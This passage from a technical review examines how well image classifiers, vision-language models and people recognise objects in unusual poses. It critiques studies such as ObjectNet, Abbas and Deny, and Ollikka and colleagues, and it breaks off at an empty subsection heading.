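For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to take new photographs, rather than selecting photographs because models failed on them. Following instructions in a phone app, each worker picked an object they had at home and photographed it in a specified room, rotation and viewpoint. The app chose these at random from four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), 50 rotations and three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side).

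To explain the rotation, the app showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from a common pose into the required one, and the box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. Workers held or propped up the object where necessary and matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. They never saw an example photograph, which might have steered them towards one design of chair. They sent in 95,824 pictures, of which the researchers kept 50,000. (A common reason for rejection was that the worker didn't own the object and had photographed a picture of it on a screen.)

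Barbu and colleagues tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that are also in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, whether the networks were allowed one guess or five. ResNet-152, for example, recognised 29% of the objects. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time, so most of the pictures are recognisable.

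The 29% is a true base rate, because no classifier's errors influenced the choice of photographs. But these photographs differ from ImageNet's in much more than rotation, including the cameras, rooms and objects. To test whether a simple difference in style explained the low accuracy, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new photographs. Accuracy rose to 39% with 8 pictures per class and to 50% with 64. If style were the only difference, retraining should have raised accuracy more.

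#### How much of the drop comes from rotation

Barbu and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the drop. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. They conclude that these three factors together explain much of the drop.

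The trouble with this method is that ranking creates a gap even when the room makes no difference. The shared classes have 164 pictures on average, or 41 per room. If the network recognises 29% of a class in every room, its measured accuracy will still vary between rooms by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The best of four such results exceeds the worst by 2.06 standard deviations on average. That is about 15 points, as large as the entire reported gap for background. (The average over all classes would be somewhat smaller, because accuracy varies less by chance in very easy and very hard classes.) For viewpoint, the same calculation yields about 10 of the 15 points. For rotation, there are only about three pictures per class for each of the 50 rotations, which leaves even more room for chance.

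This does not change the overall drop of 40 to 45 points, but it makes ObjectNet only weak evidence of how much of that drop is due to rotation.

#### The dispute over the size of the drop

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the original ObjectNet test gave the networks whole scenes. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, usually close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures contain several. If the labelled object is a teapot, a classifier that correctly names the table under it is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe the objects in their pictures as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered.

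Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on only the contents of the box. Accuracy on the cropped pictures was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in his own tests on the whole pictures, but only 10 to 15 points higher than the published results for whole pictures. His whole-picture results were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not test several altered copies of each picture and combine the predictions.

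A gain of 10 to 15 points reduces the original drop to 25 to 35 points. Borji also considers a best-case gain of 30 points and concludes that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Both sides therefore agree that these networks do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and disagree only about the size of the drop.

Cropping removes the surrounding objects but also enlarges the labelled one, and either change could explain why accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The ImageNet results in the comparison are for uncropped photographs. Cropping those might also raise accuracy, which would make the remaining gap wider than Borji estimates. However, he found some wrong labels in ObjectNet and many objects that people can recognise only after careful inspection, which limit the score any network could reach. The networks in both studies date from 2019 or earlier, so these figures don't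 describe current systems.

A detector has to find the object itself, so Borji's objection about whole scenes doesn't apply to it. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that EfficientDet, a detector, had an average precision of 51.2 on MS COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet pictures with added boxes. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds objects, labels them and places boxes around them. When an overlap of 0.5 was enough for a box to count, the scores were 70.4 and 41.6, so badly fitting boxes are not the main reason for the difference. EfficientDet scored 44 on a third set, built from the OpenImages photo collection, so a change in the source of the photographs may explain some of the loss on ObjectNet, but probably not most of it.

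### Walking around an object

Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on frames from CO3D (Common Objects in 3D), a collection of videos that crowd workers filmed while walking in a full circle around an object. They used 1,000 frames from each of ten categories that are also in ImageNet, including benches, toasters, bananas and bicycles. They left out videos that didn't fit the ImageNet class, such as sofas in the bench category.

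Abbas and Deny compared accuracy on CO3D with accuracy on the same categories in ImageNetV2, a later test set that other researchers had collected in the same way as ImageNet and that mostly shows objects in their usual poses. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on CO3D. On Abbas and Deny's own renders, average accuracy fell 29.5 points from upright to unusual poses.

They suggest that the drop on CO3D was smaller because people who walk around an object don't necessarily film it from unusual viewpoints. This is plausible, since a person who circles a bench sees its front, sides and back, but not its underside. Alcorn and colleagues' ordinary views covered a similar circle, and Inception-v3 recognised 83% of them. CO3D contains few tilted objects, so it doesn't show that networks recognise them better in photographs than in renders.

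Viewpoint may not have caused the 5.2-point drop. Accuracy fell by twice as much, 10.4 points, between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although the two sets show objects in similar poses. Differences in objects, cameras and surroundings could easily account for 5 points.

Four networks did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. Two were versions of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. But CLIP's accuracy fell on the renders of objects in unusual poses, so doing well on CO3D's videos doesn't guarantee that a network will recognise tilted objects.

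### Context as a separate cause of errors

The background behind a tilted object can itself cause errors. A plain grey background removes context that might help a network guess the label. An upright road behind an overturned jeep keeps the context but conflicts with the jeep's pose. Rotating the whole image removes that conflict.

Abbas and Deny compared these cases and found that the best networks responded differently from the weaker ones:

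| Comparison | Most weaker networks | Best networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object turned in the plane of the picture: background upright or turned with it | Better with the background upright | Better with the background turned too |
| Object in an unusual pose: natural scene or plain grey | Better with the natural scene | Better with grey |
| Upright object: background upright or turned | Somewhat worse with the background turned | No difference |

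The best networks here come mainly from two families, Noisy Student EfficientNet, trained on 300 million photographs, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion. Abbas and Deny conclude that upright features in the background help the weaker networks, while the best ones perform worse when the object and the background don't match.

A simpler explanation for Noisy Student is that its training included randomly rotated pictures, so it had already been trained on scenes turned as a whole. This explanation doesn't apply to SWAG, whose training altered pictures only by cropping and flipping them, unless the billions of Instagram photographs included many taken with a tilted phone. The improvement with a grey background is also ambiguous, because grey removes distracting detail as well as the mismatch. Putting grey behind upright objects, where there is no mismatch to remove, could separate the two effects.

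The last row of the table may still fit this account, even though a turned background doesn't match an upright object either. A mismatch could lower the correct label's score equally in both cases but change the answer only when the object is already hard to recognise. Suppose only two labels are plausible and the correct one leads by 5 in raw score, which softmax converts to a confidence of 99%. If the mismatch reduces the lead by 1, the confidence is still 98%. If the pose has already cut the lead to 0.5, the confidence starts at 62%, and the same reduction takes it to 38%, so the other label wins.

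Borji also measured the effect of background on photographs. He trained three copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on ten MS COCO classes. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole pictures, 78% with only the box around the object, and 80.3% with the object cut out and placed on a dark background. The boxes covered about a third of each picture, so much of the gain from using them may come from the larger size of the object. The further gain from cutting out the object is about 7 of the 300 test pictures and could be due to chance.

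Removing the background did not hurt the performance of Borji's network, but it made most of Abbas and Deny's networks worse at recognizing tilted objects. The type of background may explain the difference. Abbas and Deny chose scenes that suited the object and contained nothing else from ImageNet's classes, whereas MS COCO photographs often contain many other objects. Borji also trained each copy of the network on the same kind of picture used to test it, so the copy tested on cut-out objects had been trained without backgrounds.

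A background can also make an object hard to see. Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which, according to press reports, a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They suggest only that this view might have been out-of-distribution. They give no indication that the truck was in an unusual pose, so the crash is not evidence that unusual poses cause accidents.

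Alcorn and colleagues used a plain grey background in their main experiment. If Inception-v3 also does worse against grey, like most of the networks that Abbas and Deny tested, it would have recognised somewhat more than 3% of the random poses against real streets. Alcorn and colleagues expect that adding a background would not change their main findings, because they also easily found failing poses against real photographs. This shows that such failures occur with a background, but Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how common they are.

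## Whether people and newer models recognise the same images

Some poses hide the features needed to identify an object, and a wrong label on such an image should not count against a classifier. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark turned so that its head is out of sight. The best network in their study, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, labelled it as another kind of shark, and they judge that a person would certainly make the same mistake.

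The picture still shows a shark, so whether people recognise it correctly depends on how specific the label must be. A police van seen from below is recognisably a vehicle, but the lettering that identifies it as a police van is on its sides. ImageNet requires the more specific label, which may excuse some of the errors that Alcorn and colleagues counted on vans and trucks, but not the labelling of a school bus as a "punching bag".

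Another hard case is a school bus too close to the camera, which Alcorn and colleagues give as an example of an unusual pose that exists in the real world. A person can probably recognise the bus from a close-up that shows a row of windows and part of the lettering. If the close-up shows only yellow paint, it could equally be a taxi or a digger, and anyone who answers "school bus" is guessing. *Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022) argues that a correct label for such a view should not count as a success, because only chance could produce it. Its example is a long block seen from one end, which looks exactly like a cube. By the same reasoning, a wrong label shouldn't count as an error.

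Alcorn and colleagues report no human accuracy on their random poses, although asking people is the obvious way to check whether a picture still shows the object. They describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to humans, without giving a percentage. In their conclusion they also call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task", which is hard to reconcile with their view that a network should correctly label every pose of a known object. The two statements are compatible only if some poses no longer show the object, and Alcorn and colleagues don't identify those poses.

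The missing human score matters less for the 97% figure than one might expect. Let $E$ be the network's error rate and $u$ the share of sampled pictures that a person could not recognise. Assume, in the network's favour, that it gets all of those wrong as well. Its error rate on the remaining pictures is then

$$\frac{E - u}{1 - u}$$

For the median object, the network's error rate $E$ is 0.969. If people failed on half of the pictures, the network would still get 94% of the others wrong. If people recognised only the pictures that show the complete object, which by the earlier estimate could be as few as 29%, the network would get 89% of those wrong. People would have to fail on about 94% of the pictures before the network's error rate on the rest fell to 50%. Unrecognisable pictures surely contribute to the 97% error rate, but they can't explain it on their own.

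Comparison with people matters more for stronger networks, because their few errors might all be on pictures that people also fail to recognise. Abbas and Deny inspected EfficientNet's failures by eye and thought that people would avoid many of them. The network labelled a cannon turned by 90 degrees "harp" or "guillotine", a chair "plow" and a tank "shield". In many poses it labelled a bicycle as a unicycle, which is perhaps easier to understand, since a bicycle seen exactly from the front shows only one wheel. Finding out whether people make the same errors requires showing them the same pictures.

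### People and networks on the same 147 pictures

Ollikka and colleagues compared people and newer models using the renders introduced in the section on transfer. The set contains all 51 objects upright, plus 96 rotated poses chosen according to EfficientNet's successes and failures. The objects had to look different from different sides and have a clear upright pose, which ruled out balls and pens. They appear without a background.

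Twenty-four students in Finland, aged 19 to 54, took part. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. A picture then appeared for 40 milliseconds (for 12 participants) or 150 milliseconds (for the other 12), followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares. This pattern, called a mask, stops the brain from processing the image after it disappears. The participant then chose between two labels, with no time limit. Everyone saw 17 upright objects, 17 in poses that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 15 in poses that it had misclassified, and nobody saw the same object in two poses.

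Afterwards, the participants saw the same pictures again with no mask or time limit, and with both labels on the screen from the start. They took 2 seconds on average. For the five vision networks, the answer was whichever of the same two labels had the higher score.

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the raw percentages make poor performance look better than it is. If an observer recognises a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. The last column of the table shows this corrected value.

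| Observer | Upright objects | Rotated objects | Rotated, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 77% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 40% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% | 34% |

With enough time, rotation made no measurable difference to people's accuracy. The 98.9% comes from 12 of the 24 people, apparently those who had first seen the pictures for 150 milliseconds. It corresponds to about four errors in 384 answers, which Ollikka and colleagues attribute to typing slips and misunderstood labels. So nearly all of these pictures show enough to identify the object, including those that EfficientNet got wrong. The networks lost more than 32 percentage points. SWAG, the best of the five, fell from 100% to 70.1%.

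In an extra check with objects tilted by up to 10 degrees, the networks still scored between 91.1% and 100%.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate on rotated objects as the networks. This match has no special meaning, because the researchers chose the two display durations after pilot tests to keep scores between chance and perfect, and the networks' score depends on how many of EfficientNet's failures the set includes. The brief display also lowered people's accuracy on upright objects, so the rotation itself reduced their accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 32 for the networks.

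### How the choice of pictures affects the comparison

EfficientNet had already mislabelled nearly half of the rotated pictures, so the comparison could be unfair to networks in general. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the comparison using only the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People scored close to 100% on these, while the five networks averaged 80.0% and the best of them, SWAG, scored 82%. The gap shrinks from about 32 points to less than 20, which is still large.

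If anything, the poses used in this check favour the networks. Networks tend to fail on the same poses, so those that EfficientNet recognised should also be easier than average for the other five.

The check doesn't remove the influence of the wrong labels. These were labels that EfficientNet had ranked highly, which a person may not find plausible. The pairs for EfficientNet's failures include "canoe or toaster", "combination lock or airship" and "teapot or speaker". Someone who can barely make out a long, thin shape will still choose the canoe. Where EfficientNet's second-ranked label was too close to the correct one for a non-specialist, the researchers used its third or fourth instead, which kept the questions fair to people but also made them easier. A few pairs, such as "shopping cart or shopping basket", are harder to tell apart.

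The 98.9% therefore measures how well people choose between two labels, and they might do worse if they had to name each object unaided. They would probably still do well, since the seven people who named ObjectNet's photographs, many of which show rotated objects, were right about 95% of the time.

Ollikka and colleagues also argue that their selection is hardly adversarial, because EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses, a figure they take from Abbas and Deny. But in that study, 14.5% is the drop in EfficientNet's accuracy between upright and unusual poses, and the objects turned about only one axis at a time. Turning them about all three axes, as Ollikka and colleagues did, lowered every network's accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. EfficientNet's failure rate on these objects was therefore probably higher than 14.5%, which supports the researchers' argument, because selecting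 images that a network fails on is less adversarial when it fails often.

The correction hardly changes the earlier estimate of how accurate the five networks would be on unselected rotations. If EfficientNet's failure rate were 25% instead of 14.5%, the five networks' estimated accuracy would fall only from 76% to 74%. Both figures are fairer estimates than 67.1%, which gives equal weight to the poses EfficientNet got right and those it got wrong.

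### Whether people make the networks' errors

The five networks did 26 points worse on the poses that EfficientNet had failed to recognise than on the others. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups at any viewing time. With unlimited time, they made too few errors for a difference to show, so the brief displays are the better test. At 40 milliseconds, the 12 participants gave 204 answers on one group of poses and 180 on the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a difference of less than about 9 points, but not one as large as the networks'. The features that make a pose hard for networks therefore seem to be mostly different from those that make it hard for people who see it only briefly.

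Ollikka and colleagues also computed error consistency, or agreement beyond chance. Because no one saw all 96 rotated pictures, they combined the 12 people in the 40-millisecond test into four groups of three, with each group covering every picture once. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than with the groups of people. On average, human errors were not consistent with network errors.

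Part of this contrast would arise even if people and networks found the same pictures hard. A network gives the same answer every time, while a person who has caught only a glimpse often guesses, and guesses match other answers only by chance. If people at 40 milliseconds recognise 40% of the pictures and guess on the rest, as the corrected figure suggests, and the networks get all of that 40% right, the expected error consistency between a group of people and a typical network is only 0.30, whereas two networks can reach 1. The significance test also treats the 30 pairs of observers as independent, although each network appears in eight of them.

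A separate experiment helps to answer this objection. In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks* (2024), Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues showed 15 adults pictures of 176 3D objects rotated in depth. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to choose among 16 categories. People's errors were moderately consistent with other people's but much less so with the networks'. Guessing lowers agreement between two people at least as much as between a person and a network, so if guessing were the whole explanation, people should have agreed with one another no more than they did with the networks.

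Al-Tahan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than the networks throughout. Because there were 16 options, this advantage can't come from wrong labels chosen to mislead a network. Accuracy followed a similar pattern for both, dropping when objects were seen from the side and dropping further when they were seen from above or below. People and networks thus have trouble with similar ranges of angles, although they don't fail on the same pictures.

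#### Structure and detail

Ollikka and colleagues compared the errors that people and networks made on individual pictures. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds chose correctly. The networks also chose "unicycle" for a mountain bike, as EfficientNet had, but three of the four people did not. The mountain bike result supports Abbas and Deny's view that people would avoid this error, at least for that picture.

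The networks did better than people on other pictures. Every network recognised two views of a jellyfish that most people took for a lampshade. The outline and colour fit either object, and 40 milliseconds may be too short to notice the pattern on the jellyfish's body. All the networks and all four people preferred "hammerhead" for a bow tie seen from an awkward angle.

From such examples, Ollikka and colleagues propose that hurried people rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. The idea fits earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture. But it rests on a handful of pictures that the researchers interpreted after seeing the results, and nearly any error can be attributed to a misleading detail or outline. They note that a proper test would vary the texture of the 3D objects independently of their shape. If they are right, a plain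 surface should help networks recognise a rotated stretcher in some cases but make a jellyfish harder for them to recognise.

In many of the pictures that were hard for people who had little time, the object's longest axis points towards the viewer, as with a violin seen from one end, so the outline shrinks to an uninformative blob. In others, the rotation hides the part that identifies the object, such as the face of a watch. In a few, including one of a parachute, the object is only rotated within the plane of the image, which hides none of it.

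### Why people need more than a glance

People's accuracy on rotated objects rose from 69.8% to 88.4% when the display lasted 150 milliseconds instead of 40, and to 98.9% with no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

People may simply need time to gather evidence. Visual signals are noisy, and information about coarse shape, fine detail and contrast reaches the visual areas of the brain at different times. Looking for longer lets the brain average out the noise and receive the slower information.

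Another possibility is recurrence, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals seem to travel mostly forwards through the visual system, as they do in the networks tested here. Feedback then begins, and other experiments suggest that it helps people recognise partly hidden objects. A mask disrupts this feedback, which could explain the low score at 40 milliseconds.

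The extra time may also let the visual system exchange information with other parts of the brain, including frontal areas that direct attention and move the eyes, and an area in the temporal lobe that combines what a person has seen over several glances. These exchanges are thought to begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so they could explain why accuracy keeps improving beyond 150 milliseconds, but not the rise of nearly 19 points before that.

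The experiment can't decide between these explanations because duration and mask always went together. Several changes to it would help:

- Showing a picture for 40 milliseconds without a mask would let feedback continue after the picture had gone. If accuracy then rose almost to the 150-millisecond level, a lack of time to process the image would be the likelier cause, rather than a lack of time to take it in.
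- Raising the contrast while keeping the mask would supply better evidence in the same time. A large gain would favour the gathering of evidence.
- Asking people to keep their eyes still during a long display would show how much they owe to looking at one part of the object after another.

None of these would be fully conclusive. Without a mask, for instance, a fading trace of the picture may keep supplying evidence, and the brain may gather that evidence through recurrent circuits. Recording brain activity while people view the pictures could show whether correct answers on rotated objects depend on feedback.

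People still recognised 90.2% of upright objects at 40 milliseconds, so the picture had lasted long enough for the eye to take in a familiar view. This counts against the simplest version of the evidence account. Rotated objects need more of whatever step is missing. In an experiment by Jolicoeur, which Ollikka and colleagues cite as the closest to their own, the time people took to name drawings of everyday objects grew in proportion to the angle from upright. This would fit a process of mentally turning the object back, but slower gathering of evidence at larger angles could produce the same pattern.

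Longer viewing time may not be the only cause of the last rise, from 88.4% to 98.9%. People in the unlimited test were seeing each picture for the second time, though the researchers expect this made a negligible difference. They also saw the labels alongside the picture, so they could check whether an odd shape might be a stretcher, for example. In the brief tests, they had to compare the labels with their memory of the picture. Showing the labels before a brief display would reveal how much it helps to know the options while looking.

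### The vision-language models of 2024

Seven vision-language models also labelled the same 147 pictures. Six were chat models, which received each picture with the question "What's in this image?" and the two labels, and had to answer in one or two words. The seventh, SigLIP, scores how well a piece of text fits a picture, and its answer was the label with the higher score.

| Model | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
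|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

These chat models are now out of date, but their results already showed that not all large models fail on rotated objects. The two Gemini models did about as well as people with unlimited time, and GPT-4o and SigLIP did much better than the best pure vision network. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to the vision networks' average, and Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing.

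With 96 rotated pictures, the 95% margin of error for a score like GPT-4o's is about 7 points either way, so its lead over SigLIP could be due to chance. On the poses that EfficientNet got wrong, rewording the question raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 78% and lowered Gemini's from 95% to 91%. Swapping the order of the two labels had no effect. The researchers left out a few pictures for which Gemini returned a safety error instead of an answer.

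Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the chat models may have had the same advantage as people with unlimited time, because they could consider the picture with the two labels in mind. A pure vision network scores all 1,000 classes without knowing which two are the options. However, SigLIP matched GPT-4o even though it compares the picture with each label separately and cannot reconsider, which makes this explanation less likely. The chat models were also asked to answer in one or two words, so they could not reason in writing.

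The researchers' other explanation is that these models had trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. Gemini's training pictures may even have included views of the test objects, since all 51 came from Sketchfab, a public website for 3D models. The companies publish too little about their training data for anyone to check. A simple test would be to render newly made objects that have never been online.

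### Naming an object and judging how far it has turned

Papers published in 2026 test newer vision-language models on rotation, and several report striking failures. But most of them test whether a model can tell how an object has turned or what it would look like after a turn, which is a different ability from naming the object. A person can recognise an overturned bus at once without knowing whether it has rolled by 150 degrees or 180, and can judge how far an unfamiliar machine part has turned between two photographs without knowing its name.

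Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, make the difference easy to see. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, and asked 12 models about pairs of views. The objects stayed upright and turned only about the vertical axis. Detecting whether an object had turned at all was easy for the best models, but judging the size of the turn was not:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | People | Chance |
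|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 100% | – |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Is it below, equal to or above 90 degrees? | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| What is the exact angle? (multiple choice) | 34.6% | 56.5% | 11.1% |

People were not good at the last task either, but their errors were mostly near misses, such as answering 45 degrees when the correct angle was 30. Three open-source models examined more closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers, and in at least 97.5% when the researchers removed the pictures and left only the question. For any turn other than zero, these answers carried little information about the angle.

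A model can fail in this way even when its internal activations contain some of the necessary information. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the models' activations to say whether a turn was small, medium or large, and it did considerably better than the models' own answers. So a wrong answer about an angle does not prove that the model failed to encode the rotation, let alone that it failed to recognise the object.

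Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to recognition in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. They showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating one could produce the other. For photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.3% on sketches and to 75.6% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts.

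GPT-5.2 could have scored 99.5% without being able to name objects in unusual poses, because a model can match two copies of a photograph by their colours and textures, and these turns kept the same side of the object in view. The low scores are also weak evidence that a model can't name such objects. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, recognised only 0.5% of the rotated photographs as copies because it answered "no" to almost every pair. However, Qiu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when asked whether two pictures contain the same object than when asked whether one is a rotated version of the other, which suggests that they rely on what the object is rather than on its geometry.

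In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues asked nine fairly small open models what a picture would show after a half turn. One part of the test used short strings of characters that turn into other characters, as a 6 turns into a 9. Six models read more than 93% of the strings correctly both before and after the turn, but none of the nine predicted the turned string correctly more than 6.2% of the time. The turned strings also consist of ordinary upright characters, so the high reading scores don't show that the models can read upside-down text.

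In the other part of their test, models did have to identify turned pictures, using a set of 68 illustrations, icons and similar images. All nine models were less accurate on the turned versions. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, dropped from 72.1% to 58.8%. However, the researchers had chosen pictures whose meaning can change when they are turned, so the right answer often changed too. The drop therefore combines the effect of orientation with the difficulty of seeing a second meaning, and is weak evidence of how well models recognise objects that stay the same when turned, such as a bus.

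Models can also identify a whole scene without reliably keeping track of its layout. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna identified every scene, regardless of how many landmarks it had. When the viewpoint changed by at least 45 degrees, its accuracy ranged from 15% to 75% as the number of landmarks grew, with chance at 25%. None of the 14 open-weight models exceeded 31% after such a change.

Some newer networks are as good as people at comparing shapes across views. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes a task in which the observer picks out the object that doesn't match the others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT, a network trained on multiple views of the same scenes, scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9. DINOv2-Large, which handles single images and serves as VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5. The comparison covered thousands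 of trials and more than 300 people, and used invented shapes as well as chairs and tables. Because the invented shapes have no names, observers could only succeed on those trials by recognising that two views showed the same object.

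## Pose bias in training photographs as the explanation

The usual explanation for these errors is that networks learn from photographs that show too few poses. Written out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training photographs show most objects in only a few poses.
2. A network recognises an object mainly in poses close to those in its training photographs.
3. The network therefore fails in most other poses.

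Alcorn and colleagues suggested pose bias as an explanation after finding that errors transferred readily between networks. Networks that learn from the same photographs lack the same poses, which would explain why they share errors. They also suggested that networks may not tolerate even slight changes to the poses that their training photographs do show. They call the two hypotheses orthogonal, meaning that either or both could be true.

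Pose bias and fragility would produce different patterns of errors. If pose bias were the only cause, a network would be reliable at or near its training poses and fail far from them. Fragility alone would make a bus tilted by a few degrees about as hard to recognise as a bus on its roof.

### Looking for the missing poses

People tend to photograph objects from canonical views, so photographs of upright buses almost certainly far outnumber photographs of overturned ones. It is less clear how rare non-canonical poses are in ImageNet.

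Alcorn and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour search to look for training photographs that resembled the misclassified renders. They picked some of these renders at random and compared each with all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class, such as school buses or garbage trucks. They measured similarity by the distance between the outputs that a late layer of AlexNet produces for the two images. Among the five closest photographs for each render, they found none that looked similar, though their captions more cautiously call these photographs "mostly different". They take this as support for the view that the failing poses are out-of-distribution.

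AlexNet mislabels nearly all random poses, so its features are a poor guide to which pictures show similar poses. If the training set contained a photograph of an overturned bus, AlexNet would have learned to label it "school bus", and its late layers might well place it among the upright school buses. A render of a bus in the same pose was not part of the training and could end up somewhere else. The five photographs closest to the render would then be more or less arbitrary school buses, and the search could miss the overturned one. The search could therefore find no similar pose whether or not the training set contains one.

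It would have helped to add a few photographs of overturned buses to the 1,300 as a control and check whether the search finds them. Looking through all 1,300 photographs by eye would be simpler, since it takes an hour or two and doesn't depend on any network. Some collections, such as PASCAL3D+, also include pose annotations, so a program could count the buses tilted by more than 30 degrees. The nearest-neighbour search can't replace such a count, though the premise is plausible enough without it.

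Alcorn and colleagues also searched ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs covering all 1,000 classes, for the photographs closest to each render. These sometimes belonged to the class that the network had wrongly named, and some of them looked like the render. The published examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that missing poses may be only part of the problem. A bus seen from an odd angle can also resemble an ordinary view of something else, and the training set contains many photographs of that view.

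### What a network can learn from other objects

A network might learn about a pose from other objects. If the training photographs show many overturned cars but only upright buses, it might still recognise an overturned bus. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of learning in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They open by asking whether a network can identify a Ford Thunderbird from the side if its training images show the Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side.

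One of their experiments used photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions, for a total of 36 combinations. The researchers held out six combinations for the test, so that every vehicle and every direction appeared in it once. They trained networks on some of the other 30. One network might train on 18 combinations and another on more, but the total number of photographs stayed the same, so more combinations meant fewer photographs of each. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 renders of five car models in street scenes, and with handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

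Networks trained on more combinations of object and viewpoint did substantially better on the held-out combinations, even with no more training images. They did somewhat worse on new images of the combinations they had trained on. The researchers checked that the improvement didn't come merely from training viewpoints being closer to the test viewpoints. So a network can recognise an object from a direction missing from its training images of that object, if the training set as a whole is varied enough.

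The accuracy figures need some care, because the networks had to name both the object and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues combined the two accuracies into their geometric mean, so a network that names 90% of objects and 40% of viewpoints correctly scores

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

The combined score rose consistently with the number of combinations, but accuracy on the individual tasks did not always rise. The researchers attributed this to chance in which combinations they held out.

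#### Selective and invariant neurons

Madan and colleagues also propose a mechanism. A neuron in a network is a unit that outputs a number for each picture. It is selective if it responds more to one category than to the others. To recognise a Thunderbird from a new side, a network needs neurons that are selective for the Thunderbird and also invariant, meaning they respond about equally to it from every viewpoint.

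They measure both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\hat{a}$ be a neuron's average response to its preferred category and $\bar{a}$ its average response to the rest. Its selectivity $S$ and invariance $I$ are

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest average responses to the preferred category across the viewpoints. The square root of $S \times I$ is the neuron's specialisation score.

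Suppose a neuron's response to the Thunderbird is 1 from the front and 0 from four other viewpoints, and its response to the other cars is 0. Its selectivity is perfect, but its invariance and score are both 0. It would not help recognize a Thunderbird from the side. Another neuron's response to the Thunderbird ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints and averages 0.8, while its response to the other cars averages 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8 and its score is 0.69.

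Networks trained on more combinations had higher typical scores in the last convolutional layer and higher accuracy on held-out combinations. Networks that learned the two tasks separately also had higher scores and did much better on held-out combinations than networks that used the same layers for both tasks, although sharing layers gave equal or slightly better results on familiar combinations. These results fit the proposed mechanism. However, varied training could raise the scores and the accuracy independently, so the correlation doesn't prove that the specialised neurons are responsible.

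The conditions behind these results favoured the networks. All the vehicles stood upright, and for each direction tested, the training images showed several other vehicles from that direction. In ImageNet, views from below are probably rare for nearly all vehicles, so a network has few other objects to learn them from.

#### Which new orientations a network can handle

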